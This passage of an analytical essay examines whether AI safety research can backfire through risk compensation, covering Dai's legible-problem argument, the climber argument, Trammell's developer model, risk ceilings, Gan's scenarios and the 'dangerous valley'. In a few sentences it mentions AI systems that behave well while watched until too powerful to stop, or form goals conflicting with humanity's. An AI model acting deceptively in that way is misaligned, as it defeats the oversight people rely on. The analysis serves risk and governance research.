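Safety research might also lead companies to deploy AI sooner, before anyone has dealt with less obvious dangers. Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can recognise and understand it. They are unlikely to deploy a system while such a problem remains open. Solving it therefore brings the release closer and leaves less time to work on the problems they don't see. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems may have little or even negative value, and that making a hidden problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

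Suppose a system has one visible problem and one hidden problem, each with a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. Research on the hidden problem lowers its risk by 2 percentage points a year. If leaders wait four years for a solution to the visible problem and then release the system, the risk at release is 2 percent. If extra research solves the visible problem after one year and they release the system then, the risk is 8 percent, four times as high.

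But if the leaders would have released the system after one year anyway, with both problems unsolved, the risk would have been about 17 percent, and the same research cuts it to 8 percent. So whether the research lowers or raises risk depends on whether the leaders would have waited without it.

One reader of Dai's essay doubted that leaders would hold back a system with a visible flaw. Alignment problems remain unsolved, and AI companies keep deploying new systems. About a week after Grok praised Hitler, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. This is only one example, and leaders might be more cautious about a problem that could kill them, but it is evidence that a visible flaw won't always stop a release.

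Another reader distrusted any argument that opposes a useful improvement because people will respond badly to it. The fear that face masks would make people careless was an argument of this kind, and the trials did not support it. Dai replied that one could defend research on more powerful AI in the same way, by assuming that others will make it safe before they use it.

Dai also mentions a counterargument from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that work on the visible problems of current models may teach researchers what they need to solve harder, less visible ones. In the example, the extra research would then reduce the hidden risk faster than 2 points a year, and an early release would be less dangerous.

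### The doomed rock climber

Casper's argument depends on companies responding to safety by doing more. Cappelen and colleagues argue instead that a system grows more powerful as long as it keeps working, and that a safeguard lets it keep working for longer. Their argument doesn't require anyone to change their mind about how much risk to accept.

In *AI Safety*, whose subtitle is *A Climb to Armageddon?*, the rock climber who is certain to fall asks for chalk when she is four feet above the ground. A fall from there would break a few bones, but with chalk she would get high enough to risk death. The paper applies the same reasoning to AI in four premises:

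- **Certain failure:** A safety failure will occur. For AI, the philosophers suggest counting an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- **Getting worse:** The more powerful you expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse you expect the world to be.
- **Comparison:** With safety measures, you expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure than without them.
- **Common decency:** If you expect an action to make things worse, you shouldn't do it.

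Together, these claims imply that people should not provide the safety measures. The philosophers present this as a puzzle, because the reasoning seems sound but most people find the conclusion hard to believe.

The argument requires only that higher falls be worse on average. The ground below the climber may have spikes in some places and pillows in others, so a high fall could turn out better than a low one. The argument doesn't apply to every safeguard. Sterilizing surgical instruments doesn't make them more powerful, so it cannot make a later accident worse.

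Expected deaths depend greatly on how certain failure is, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a failure in the first year would kill 10,000 people, the death toll from a failure rises 50 percent each year as AI grows more powerful, and the world abandons AI after the first failure. The table gives the expected deaths if AI keeps growing more powerful indefinitely and if people safely end its use after five years.

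| Chance of failure each year | Growth never ends | Use ends after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20,000 | 15,300 |
| 40% | 40,000 | 16,400 |
| 10% | No limit | 10,000 |
| 1% | No limit | 1,300 |

If growth never ends, failure is certain, and a small improvement in safety doubles the expected deaths. Growth can be unlimited only in the formula, because deaths can't exceed the population. If growth ends after five years, a small improvement still slightly increases expected deaths, but a large one prevents most of them because AI will then probably never fail.

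### Optimism, holism and mitigation

*AI Safety* considers three kinds of objection. Optimists reject the first premise and think that safety can improve faster than danger grows. Showing that disasters will be rarer isn't enough, because a longer wait before the first disaster makes that disaster worse.

The philosophers give three reasons for doubt. First, safety depends on fallible people and equipment, such as programmers, regulators and shutdown devices, and the philosophers think these can only become so reliable. They call this "bottlenecking". Second, safety requires a precision that causing damage does not. They call this the "perfection barrier" and compare it to hitting an ever smaller part of a dartboard. Third, AI might help to make AI safe, but the balance between its protective and destructive abilities would fluctuate. If the destructive abilities get ahead even briefly when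 systems are very powerful, the result could be catastrophic.

The first reason matters most. If the yearly chance of failure never falls below some fixed level, however low, failure is certain in the long run. But if the chance starts at 10 percent and halves every year, the chance that AI will ever fail is only about 19 percent. Bottlenecks make such steady improvement hard to believe, but they don't prove that people will keep making AI more powerful forever. If AI stops becoming more powerful, the safeguards no longer enable a worse failure.

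The paper's second group, the holists, argue that it's a mistake to look only at the first failure, because its size can be a poor guide to total harm. In one example, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack larger, but 2,000 fewer people die.

The philosophers accept this for the terrorist but doubt that the larger AI disasters would be equally unavoidable. Destroying the village might lead the town to protect itself. They also suggest that seemingly safe AI will attract more funding and become dangerous sooner. This is close to Casper's mechanism, and it would hasten a catastrophe, whereas the climber's chalk delays the fall.

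Other holists think that a serious failure would teach people how to avoid the next one, or that the benefits of AI outweigh even a final catastrophe. The philosophers answer that each new attempt to develop AI raises the same problem, and that nobody knows enough about AI's long-term effects to count on the benefits. They admit they have no decisive reply to someone who expects a large first failure to make people give up AI for good.

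Mitigation, which limits the damage when a failure happens, casts doubt on the second premise, because a powerful system with good protection around it might do less harm than a weak one without any. The philosophers don't object to ordinary measures such as antiviral drugs, unless those measures encourage faster development of powerful AI. They also admit that adding handles to the cliff could be a great idea, since the climber could use them both to climb and to catch herself if she fell.

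They still expect mitigation to face the same limits as prevention. Mitigation could even do harm if it made the date of failure less predictable. In the earlier example, with damage growing by 50 percent a year, a failure in year five kills about 51,000 people. An even chance of failure in year three or year seven gives the same average date but about 68,000 expected deaths. Protection that halved the deaths from any failure would easily outweigh this effect.

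### Pauses, warning shots and survival

In an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that it assumed its conclusion. That seems too harsh, because each premise is a separate claim that someone could reject. Another reader said the paper had overlooked pausing, which some people consider the central safety measure. Unlike chalk, a pause keeps the climber where she is, so it doesn't satisfy the comparison premise, and the argument gives no reason to oppose it. The philosophers do mention a ban on some AI research as a possible policy.

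Casper is sympathetic to the climber argument, but he raised it as a reason to worry about slowing AI down. Slower development could postpone small failures too. The argument would count against a slowdown only if the slowdown made AI more powerful at its first failure, and it is not obvious why it would.

Two of the philosophers later relaxed the assumption of certain doom. *AI Survival Stories* (2025), by Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways in which humanity could survive. Scientific barriers could keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people could ban the research. If neither happened, the systems' own goals could keep them from destroying humanity, or people could reliably detect and disable dangerous ones. The two papers are consistent, because an accident could kill 10,000 people without threatening humanity's survival.

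Any one of the four would be enough for humanity to survive. If each independently had a 50 percent chance of working, humanity would be destroyed only about 6 percent of the time. If they all worked or failed together, the figure would be 50 percent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) raises the same question about alignment techniques, which protect much less in combination if they share weaknesses.

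The survival paper also suggests that preventing small accidents might make a ban less likely, because a serious accident could persuade people to stop dangerous research. Sterri and Skjelbred find this plausible but object to using accidents as a strategy. They doubt that it is morally acceptable to let people be seriously harmed for a ban that may never happen. The accident would also have to be alarming enough to cause action but not so large that it was too late to act. Companies could dismiss a small accident as a technical fault, and a deceptive system might behave well until it was too powerful to stop. Campaigners would have little credibility if they had done nothing to prevent the accident. Sterri and Skjelbred suggest using public anger about job losses to win a ban instead, although they admit that allowing rapid job losses also raises ethical problems.

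Svarc (2025) challenges the survival paper more directly in *Defending Alignment*, arguing that it doesn't show that extremely powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne respond by defending their doubts about alignment, including the claim that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones. If Svarc is right, a final catastrophe is less likely, which also weakens the climber argument somewhat, though misuse could still cause a failure that kills 10,000 people.

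### Research that finds danger and buys time

Both arguments are mainly about research that makes systems safer. But according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), much AI safety research evaluates risk. Such research may show that a system is more dangerous than its developer thought, and so give the developer a reason to wait.

Casper's premise that safety work makes powerful systems cheaper to build may be false for evaluation research, because bad news raises the expected cost of going ahead. Casper would probably agree, since none of the programmes he would halt is mainly about evaluation, and his own work includes tampering with models to find harmful behavior. Evaluation also gives a reason to doubt the comparison premise in the climber argument. A climber who learns that the rock above her is loose may come down, which makes a high fall less likely.

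A good evaluation result can encourage a company to deploy a system. Suppose two of a company's ten planned systems are dangerous. Without a test, it releases five at random, including one dangerous system on average. With a perfect test, it releases only the eight safe ones. If the test catches only one of the two dangerous systems and the company releases everything that passes, it releases nine systems, including one dangerous one. A test that catches less than half of the dangerous systems on average would therefore lead to more dangerous releases than no test.

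Safety work can also give researchers more time. Methods for controlling a system that may not be aligned could let them study it safely while they look for a more lasting solution. In Casper's argument, the extra time helps if it reduces risk by more than any additional deployment raises it, which would contradict the claim that deployment responds more than proportionally. In the climber analogy, more time is dangerous if the climber uses it to go higher. For AI, it helps if people use it to make failure avoidable, which challenges the first premise, or to limit the damage, which challenges the second.

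Developers who hold back capabilities can get more out of safety research and evaluation. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if developers race, safety research will have made less progress by the time AI reaches any given level of capability. Evaluation also loses much of its value in a race, because a company that learns its next system would be too dangerous may build it anyway.

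## How a single AI developer would respond to a safety gain

Casper expects companies to respond to safer systems by building more of them, but he doesn't estimate how strong that response would be. In *Notes on Risk Compensation*, the economist Philip Trammell models how one developer with no rivals would respond. His model is deliberately simple, and he doesn't claim to know whether the effect is large for AI. The model shows which facts about a developer determine whether safety work lowers or raises the chance of catastrophe.

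Trammell's example from real AI development is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they would rate highly. This makes models more reliable, so some companies may have felt comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have.

### One developer's choice

In Trammell's model, an AI system either causes an existential catastrophe (such as human extinction) as soon as the developer deploys it, or is safe. *S* is the amount of safety work. *C* stands for how capable the system is and how widely the developer deploys it. The chance of survival is

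*P* = exp(−*C*/*S*)

where exp(*x*) means the number 2.718 raised to the power *x*. If safety work doubles, the developer can double *C* without changing the chance of survival. *C* = 0 doesn't mean that there is no AI at all. A reader pointed out that some useful AI poses no threat of catastrophe, and Trammell replied that *C* = 0 is the highest level of capability at which survival is still certain.

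The developer's utility, a number for how much it values an outcome, is 0 after a catastrophe and *C* + *k* if all goes well. Here *k* is the value of life without dangerous AI, compared with catastrophe. Trammell can simply add *C* because he measures capabilities by what they are worth to the developer, so one more unit of *C* is whatever improvement adds one unit of utility. The developer chooses *C* to maximise

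expected utility = exp(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*)

A little more capability increases what the developer gets if all goes well, by a proportion of 1/(*C* + *k*) per unit. It also lowers the chance of survival, by a proportion of 1/*S* per unit. The developer should keep going until these are equal, which happens when *C* + *k* = *S*. Its best choice is therefore

*C* = *S* − *k* if *S* is greater than *k*, and otherwise *C* = 0

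Putting this back into the formula for survival gives *P* = exp(−1 + *k*/*S*) whenever the developer deploys anything dangerous. The effect of safety work then depends entirely on *k*:

| Safety work (*S*) | Survival if *k* = −1 | Survival if *k* = 0 | Survival if *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 37% | 100% |
| 2 | 22% | 37% | 61% |
| 4 | 29% | 37% | 47% |
| 8 | 32% | 37% | 42% |

If the developer thinks life without AI is as bad as catastrophe (*k* = 0), the chance of survival is 37 percent no matter how much safety work people do. If it thinks life without AI is better than catastrophe, which Trammell considers the more typical view, safety work makes catastrophe more likely. Safety work helps only if the developer thinks life without AI is worse than catastrophe, and such a developer already takes enormous risks.

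When *k* is positive and safety work doubles, *C* + *k* has to double as well. Since *k* stays the same, *C* must more than double. The risk from each unit of *C* only halves, so total risk rises. This is the same condition for backfire as with fuel.

Suppose *k* is 1 and safety work rises from 2 to 4. If the developer kept *C* at 1, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 39 percent to 22 percent. Instead, the developer raises *C* to 3, and the risk rises to 53 percent. The compensation share is 178 percent.

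The developer can respond this way only because it chooses after the safety work is finished. If it settled its plans first and outside researchers then made the system safer, the chance of survival would rise by the full amount. Trammell thinks reality is somewhere between these two cases, because people respond to one another's work after a delay. He leaves out the possibility that a developer may do less safety work of its own because outsiders are doing more. Economists call this crowding out, and it could cancel some of the benefit even if the developer deployed nothing extra.

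### Carrots and potatoes

Trammell explains the result by comparing the developer to someone shopping for carrots, which represent capabilities, and potatoes, which represent the chance of survival. Safety work lets the developer have more capability for the same reduction in the chance of survival, just as better farming makes carrots cheaper. A government that wants people to eat more potatoes would not normally pay to improve carrot farming.

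When carrots get cheaper, a shopper who likes both carrots and potatoes in a stew may spend some of the savings on potatoes, while one who treats them as interchangeable will switch to carrots. A developer with *k* = 0 is exactly between these cases, like a shopper whose utility is the number of carrots multiplied by the number of potatoes. If she has $12 and both vegetables cost $1 each, she buys six of each. If the price of carrots then halves, she buys 12 carrots and still six potatoes.

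A positive *k* is like having some carrots at home. If the shopper has two, she buys 5 carrots and 7 potatoes at the old prices. When the price of carrots halves, she buys 11 carrots and only 6.5 potatoes. She was spending more on potatoes because she had carrots at home, and when carrots get cheaper she moves some of that money to carrots.

The comparison doesn't depend on the exact formula for survival. At *C* = 0 survival is certain with or without safety work, so the benefit of safety work starts at zero and must grow, on average, as *C* rises. Similarly, a price cut on carrots saves the most money for the people who buy the most. Trammell also tried a formula in which risk rises slowly at first, *P* = 1 − *C*²/*S*. With *k* = 0, survival was again constant, this time at 67 percent.

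His claim that all his results also hold for *P* = *S*/(*C* + *S*) is less convincing. With that formula, once *S* is greater than *k*, each increase in *C* raises expected utility, so the developer has no best choice and would keep adding capability forever. The shopping comparison still applies, but the developer needs some other reason to stop.

### When more capability stops being useful

In reality, extra capability eventually stops being worth its cost, even if safety is no concern. Trammell adds this to the model as an upper limit on *C*. With a limit of 3 and *k* = 1, the results are:

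| Safety work (*S*) | Capabilities chosen (*C*) | Chance of survival (*P*) | Developer's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.69 | 2.7 |
| 16 | 3 | 0.83 | 3.3 |

Until *S* reaches 4, the developer uses each safety gain to add capability, and the chance of survival falls. After that, adding capability no longer benefits the developer, so further safety work raises the chance of survival. A developer that starts at *S* = 2, with a 61 percent chance of survival, needs three times as much safety work to get back to 61 percent.

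The sudden stop at *S* = 4 is unrealistic, and Trammell is suspicious of it too. He thinks making planes 1 percent safer would probably make pilots slightly more careless, but not 1 percent more. The true curve is more likely to bend gradually.

The developer's response could also be steeper. If *C* has an upper limit of 3 and survival is *S*/(*C* + *S*), the developer deploys nothing dangerous until *S* passes 1, then jumps straight to the limit. Survival drops from 100 percent to about 25 percent, then recovers to 40 percent at *S* = 2 and 73 percent at *S* = 8. This may be closer to the position of a company with one very powerful model, which it can either release or hold back.

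The developer's expected utility rises in every row of the table, even where survival becomes less likely. The developer could always keep *C* the same and be safer, so it adds capability only if it prefers the result. People who value life without AI more than the developer does may not prefer that result.

One reader doubted that AI companies and safety researchers want such different things, and thought they mostly disagree about how large the risks are. Trammell agreed that this could be the bigger factor. But he still expected people who care mainly about the next few decades to be more likely to work on capabilities, and those who care about the very long-term future to be more likely to work on safety.

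### How much developers hold back

Because of the upper limit, the deciding condition is restraint, the gap between what a developer deploys and what it would deploy if safety were no concern. In the table, a developer at *S* = 2 deploys a third of what it would like to, so it has a lot of room to deploy more, while a developer at *S* = 4 or above has none.

Trammell illustrates restraint by comparing heroin with alcohol. Fewer people use heroin, mostly because it is so dangerous, and it currently causes fewer deaths. He thinks that if heroin were exactly as safe as alcohol, more people would eventually use it than now drink, and it would kill more people than alcohol does now. This is a thought experiment, and the law also deters heroin use, though Trammell replies that heroin is illegal largely because it is dangerous. The comparison shows why a safeguard for something people mostly avoid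 could have a very different effect from one for something they already use freely.

A reader of Trammell's post objected that AI developers are not showing much restraint. In this view, the world may keep building AI at nearly full speed until things end very well or very badly. Safety work would then be straightforwardly good, because developers could hardly speed up in response.

The same reader thought that safety work could backfire in a future where everyone is holding back and earlier research makes them less worried. But developers would then be much safer if they agreed about the danger, because otherwise the most optimistic one would go ahead. The reader argued that a lot of technical safety work helps people agree by showing how large the risks are and how much various precautions reduce them. Some of the work that seems most likely to backfire could therefore be useful in that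 situation.

Trammell accepted most of this. He edited his introduction to say that he didn't know whether compensation was a big problem for AI, and he agreed that developers were not showing much restraint at the time. He expects that to change if they become able to build systems that could bring about a utopia but also carry a large risk of disaster. A developer might then hold back far more, and a safety gain would affect its plans more. He wrote this in 2024, so how well it describes developers now depends on what they have released and held back since.

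If he is right, past experience with AI could be misleading. Safety work might cause little extra deployment for years because developers had few worries, and then cause much more once the systems became frightening. But by then developers would also have become more careful. In the table, survival is more likely at *S* = 2, where the developer holds back, than at *S* = 4, where it doesn't.

Overall, Trammell guesses that compensation is usually only partial. Most studied safety measures seem to help at least somewhat. Even full compensation takes time, so the risk is lower until the extra deployment happens.

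### Which safety work is hardest to offset

Trammell recommends safety work that makes a moderately capable system safer without making a much more capable one safe enough to deploy. He compares this to lowering the price of potatoes instead of carrots.

Suppose a developer values life without AI at 1, a successful moderate system at 3 and a successful advanced system at 6. The moderate system has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and the advanced one has a 70 percent chance. The developer picks whichever option has the highest expected value:

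| Safety work | Expected value of moderate system | Expected value of advanced system | Developer's choice | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 1.8 | Moderate | 20% |
| Halves the moderate system's risk | 2.7 | 1.8 | Moderate | 10% |
| Cuts the advanced system's risk to 50% | 2.4 | 3.0 | Advanced | 50% |
| Halves both risks | 2.7 | 3.9 | Advanced | 35% |

Halving both risks changes the developer's choice and raises the resulting risk from 20 percent to 35 percent, while the more limited improvement cuts it to 10 percent. If the developer's choice stayed the same, halving both risks would give the best result.

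Safety work on advanced systems can still be worthwhile. If the developer is going to build the advanced system anyway, only work on that system helps. Trammell also notes that developers may already be working hard on the safety of systems they are about to deploy. Outside work on those systems could crowd out the developers' own, which is less likely for systems that are still years away.

Trammell prefers safety work where developers will need a long time to build the extra capability it makes acceptable. The value of *k* also matters, because work that makes capabilities cheaper should cause less compensation among people who are less satisfied with life without AI. He suggests that such work might therefore be safer in China than in the United States, because China is poorer, but the comparison reverses if Chinese decision-makers are more satisfied.

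He also favors work that lowers risk by more than developers realize, because they respond to the risk they perceive. This is hard to do, since developers usually have to know about a safety technique to use it.

Dai's argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* fits this model well. If company leaders hold a system back because of problems they can see, solving those problems removes their reason to wait, while work on hidden problems does not. One reader added that a project's value can change partway through, because research might make a hidden problem visible before solving it. Solving it would then bring deployment closer while other problems were still hidden. Another reader replied that if problems become visible gradually, trying to solve a partly visible one is probably a good way to make it more visible.

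Trammell's remaining suggestions go beyond making the system itself safer. They include evaluations, and government rules that both require more safety work and limit capabilities. He warns that these could also backfire, though for different reasons.

### Ceilings that turn safety into speed

Aviation regulators already use risk ceilings, such as a maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, calls such ceilings the most direct link between risk and its effect on society. It also describes them as hard to apply to AI, because general-purpose models have so many uses and effects that their risks are difficult to estimate reliably.

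*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, makes a more specific proposal. Independent assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the government would set a limit, for example less than 1 percent existential risk per month. This is the group's best guess at the ideal system, but it expects the system to need more preparation than other rules and to be difficult to run well. A company that stayed at 1 percent per month would still run a total risk of about 11 percent over a year, and three such companies would together run a risk of about 30 percent.

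A ceiling makes compensation part of the rule. Suppose a regulator in Trammell's model allows a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. The developer can then choose *C* up to about 0.105 × *S*, so doubling the safety work doubles the capability it may deploy. The table compares this with a limit on capability itself, again with *k* = 1 and no use for *C* above 3:

| Safety work (*S*) | Risk with no rule | Risk under a 10% ceiling | Capability allowed by the ceiling | Risk if *C* may not exceed 1 |
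|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39% | 10% | 0.21 | 39% |
| 4 | 53% | 10% | 0.42 | 22% |
| 8 | 31% | 10% | 0.84 | 12% |
| 16 | 17% | 10% | 1.69 | 6% |

Under the ceiling, the compensation share is 100 percent, as in Wilde's theory of drivers with a fixed target level of risk. But the risk is still much lower than with no rule, so full compensation is not an argument against a ceiling. It does mean that safety researchers can't lower the risk further unless the regulator also lowers the ceiling, just as efficient cars can't bring emissions below a carbon cap. This changes when *S* reaches about 28. The developer then has no more useful capability to add, and the risk falls below 10 percent without a change in the rule.

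With a fixed limit on capability, all of the safety gain goes into lower risk, but people give up the benefits of more capable systems even after those systems have become fairly safe.

### A ceiling on monthly risk

The AI Futures Project's limit applies to each month, so the total risk also depends on how long development takes. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies this by modelling a developer that divides its computing power between serving customers, capabilities research and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later AI model less dangerous. The danger comes partly from each month that a model is in use and partly from each step to a more capable model.

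Gan's main scenario uses the AI Futures Project's judgments. At full speed, developers take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe along the way. Each of three companies has a risk ceiling of about 1.6 percent per month. A developer that would exceed the ceiling slows down just enough to comply and moves the spare computing power into safety research.

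The results depend heavily on how productive safety research is, meaning how much protection a month of it provides:

| Productivity of safety research, compared with the main scenario | Delay caused by the ceiling | Risk of catastrophe at full speed | Risk of catastrophe under the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 76 months | 98% | 99% |
| 50% | 33 months | 94% | 88% |
| 100% | 12 months | 75% | 65% |

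Under a monthly ceiling on risk, more productive safety research lets the developer move faster. Raising productivity from half its assumed value to the full value shortens the delay by 21 months, but it also lowers total risk because the developer spends fewer months close to the limit. A monthly ceiling therefore produces only partial compensation, unlike a ceiling on total risk, which produces full compensation. When safety research is weak, a monthly ceiling can even raise total risk, because years of slow development can add up to more danger than a short period at full speed.

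A developer can also meet the same ceiling much more safely. In one of Gan's plans, the developer spends the first year entirely on safety research, then follows its original development schedule a year late while still putting all the computing power it can spare into safety. Under the main scenario's assumptions, the risk of catastrophe is 2 percent instead of 65 percent.

This plan also shows how a safety gain can disappear. If safety research is only 69 percent as productive as assumed, the plan just meets the ceiling and leaves a risk of about 8 percent. If productivity then rises to the assumed level, a developer that kept to the plan would cut the risk to 2 percent and have more protection than the ceiling requires. It could instead switch to a plan with only 7.5 months of initial safety research and more computing power for customers, which also meets the ceiling and leaves a risk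 of about 8 percent. The developer would then have used almost the whole safety gain to finish 4.5 months earlier and to reduce the loss of customer services over five years from 13 percent to 4.1 percent.

Rules that fix how developers divide their computing power prevent a safety gain from speeding up development. In one example, developers may spend at most 7.7 percent of their computing power on capability research and must spend 25 percent on safety. Development then takes 30 months however productive the safety research is. When the risk at full speed is held at 75 percent, this rule cuts the risk by 15 percentage points if safety research is a quarter as productive as assumed, and by 59 points if it is as productive as assumed. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the risk by about 5 points, because dangerous systems are in use for longer before development is complete.

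Gan presents these figures as the consequences of the AI Futures Project's judgments. They are not forecasts, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. Gan also assumes that assessors can measure the risk correctly.

### When developers choose their own speed

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a similar scenario without a ceiling. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on capability research. The paper compares two cases. In the first, three developers compete for a commercial prize. In the second, a common rule sets one share for all three to maximise their joint payoff. The second case is closer to Trammell's single developer, because the common rule reflects the whole risk to the companies and gives none of them a reason to get ahead.

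| Productivity of safety research | Risk if research share stays at 50% | Competing developers: research share | Competing developers: risk | Common rule: research share | Common rule: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 86% | 95% | 89% | 0.01% | 7.4% |
| 100% | 75% | 50% | 75% | 0.06% | 5.8% |
| 125% | 63% | 61% | 66% | 0.22% | 4.9% |
| 150% | 51% | 78% | 59% | 0.55% | 4.3% |
| 200% | 32% | 95% | 44% | 1.96% | 3.5% |

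When safety research becomes more productive than in the main scenario, competing developers speed up, which offsets 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain. Under the common rule, research speeds up by a much larger proportion, but the risk still falls. In both cases the speedup offsets only part of the gain, whereas in Trammell's model a developer with positive *k* and plenty of restraint responds so strongly that catastrophe becomes more likely.

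The two models give different results largely because they treat the reward for taking risks differently. In Trammell's model, a developer can use a safety gain to build something more valuable. In Gan's, every developer is heading for the same final level of capability, and under the common rule the only reward for going faster is getting there sooner. Trammell's assumption seems more realistic if safer methods let developers attempt systems they would never otherwise have built, and Gan's if developers will build the same systems anyway and are only choosing when.

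Safety gains don't always make developers speed up in Gan's model. When productivity rises from 75 to 100 percent, competing developers cut their research share from 95 to 50 percent, and the risk falls from 89 to 75 percent. Developers race ahead when safety research is weak because an extra month of waiting adds too little protection to justify the delay, but waiting becomes more worthwhile as the research improves. In Evans's terms, the feedback is positive over this range because the developers' response adds to the safety gain.

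## Harm to others and competition between developers

The developer in Trammell's model has no rivals, and it takes extra risk only when it prefers the result. A real AI company would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, and it may lose its market if a rival gets ahead. Either factor can lead it to release a system that does more harm than good overall, and both affect how it responds when its systems become safer.

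### The dangerous valley

A system can be safe enough for its developer to deploy but still too dangerous for society to benefit. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call this range of safety levels the dangerous valley. Even a selfish developer will keep a very dangerous system in the laboratory, and will deploy a very safe one, which is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Safety work that makes a very dangerous system just safe enough to release can therefore leave society worse off.

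Suppose that deployment is worth 10 to the developer and 20 to society as a whole, and that a catastrophe would cost the developer 100 and society 1,000. The developer gains on average if the chance of catastrophe is below 10 percent, but society gains only if it is below 2 percent.

| Chance of catastrophe | Value of deploying to the developer | Does it deploy? | Result for society |
|---|---|---|---|
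| 12% | −2 | No | 0 |
| 8% | +2 | Yes | −60 |
| 5% | +5 | Yes | −30 |
| 1% | +9 | Yes | +10 |

Cutting the risk from 12 to 8 percent lowers society's payoff from 0 to −60, while cutting it to 1 percent raises the payoff to +10. Society does worst when the risk is just below 10 percent, where the developer has only just become willing to deploy. Each further percentage point cut from the risk adds 10 to society's payoff.

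Safety work does harm in this example only if the developer would otherwise have held the system back. If it would have deployed the system with a 9 percent risk anyway, lowering the risk to 5 percent reduces society's loss from 70 to 30.

The valley can also appear before deployment. Guest and colleagues point out that a very capable model might be dangerous during training, so a developer could respond to a safety gain by starting a training run it would otherwise have avoided. Regulators and the public can make the same mistake if they stop objecting because of a modest improvement.

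Guest and colleagues place the valley third in a rough ranking of four ways that supporting alignment research could do harm. They still expect such support to be very beneficial overall if governments and developers take precautions.

### Licences and other remedies

Their main remedy is a licensing system that lets a regulator block any deployment that carries more risk than society is willing to accept. If the regulator in the example allows only systems with a risk below 2 percent, the valley disappears. Cutting the risk from 12 to 8 percent then changes nothing, because the system still can't be deployed, and cutting it to 1 percent still gives +10. A limit of 5 percent would leave a shallower valley, in which society could lose up to 30.

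A licence, like a cap on energy use, limits how far people can respond to an improvement. But the regulator has to be able to tell a risk of 8 percent from one of 1 percent, and it has to put society's interests first. Guest and colleagues think a government is more likely to put society first than a company with obligations to its shareholders, partly because the government may gain less from the deployment.

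Another remedy is a "windfall clause", under which a developer gives away part of any profits above a very high threshold. If the developer in the example keeps 2 of its 10, it will deploy only when the risk is below 2 percent. Society still gains 20 from a successful deployment, because other people receive the remaining 8.

Legal liability could have the same effect by raising the developer's losses. The developer would have to lose 500 in a catastrophe instead of 100. This is less than the full 1,000 because the developer also receives only half of the benefit. But a company worth 100 can't pay 500, so liability would work only if the company had insurance or had already set the money aside.

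Guest and colleagues also want fewer organisations to be able to release a dangerous system. Governments could restrict access to the largest computing clusters, and developers could protect their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Suppose each organisation with a certain system has a 20 percent chance of misjudging the risk badly enough to release it. If five organisations have the system and make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 67 percent. However, such restrictions can concentrate power.

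*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use. A weak safety rule that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe, possibly because the developer does less safety work when it knows the specialist will have to meet the standard. Stronger rules in the right place can improve both safety and performance, and can benefit the companies that have to follow them.

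### How rivals spend a safety breakthrough

Competition can cancel out a safety gain even if developers care about avoiding catastrophe. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) provides an interactive model of this problem, developed with Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, by Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Trager, explains how the app works.

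For each company, a curve shows the best performance it can achieve at each level of safety. A company that accepts more risk can build a more capable system, much as an investor can accept more risk for a higher expected return. A safety breakthrough shifts the curve, making a system with the same performance safer. But each company can then move along the new curve, accepting more risk for higher performance, and it has a strong reason to do so if its rivals might. In some cases this cancels the whole safety gain.

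A simple version shows how. Suppose two identical companies compete for a prize, and each company's chance of winning is its share of their combined performance. Only the winner deploys its system, and the system is safe with probability exp(−*kx*), where *x* is its performance and *k* is the danger that each unit of performance adds. If a catastrophe would cost each company *d* times the value of the prize, the best choice for both is

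*x* = 1 ÷ (2(1 + *d*)*k*)

When a breakthrough halves *k*, both companies double their performance and the risk stays the same. Their chances of winning don't change either, but a company that hadn't kept up would have been less likely to win.

This continues only until more performance becomes impractical. Suppose the limit is *x* = 1. The table compares two companies that would lose nothing in a catastrophe except the prize (*d* = 0) with two more cautious ones that would lose four times its value (*d* = 4):

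| Danger per unit of performance (*k*) | Less cautious: performance | Less cautious: risk | More cautious: performance | More cautious: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 39% | 0.13 | 10% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 33% | 0.25 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 18% | 0.50 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| 0.05 | 1 | 5% | 1 | 5% |

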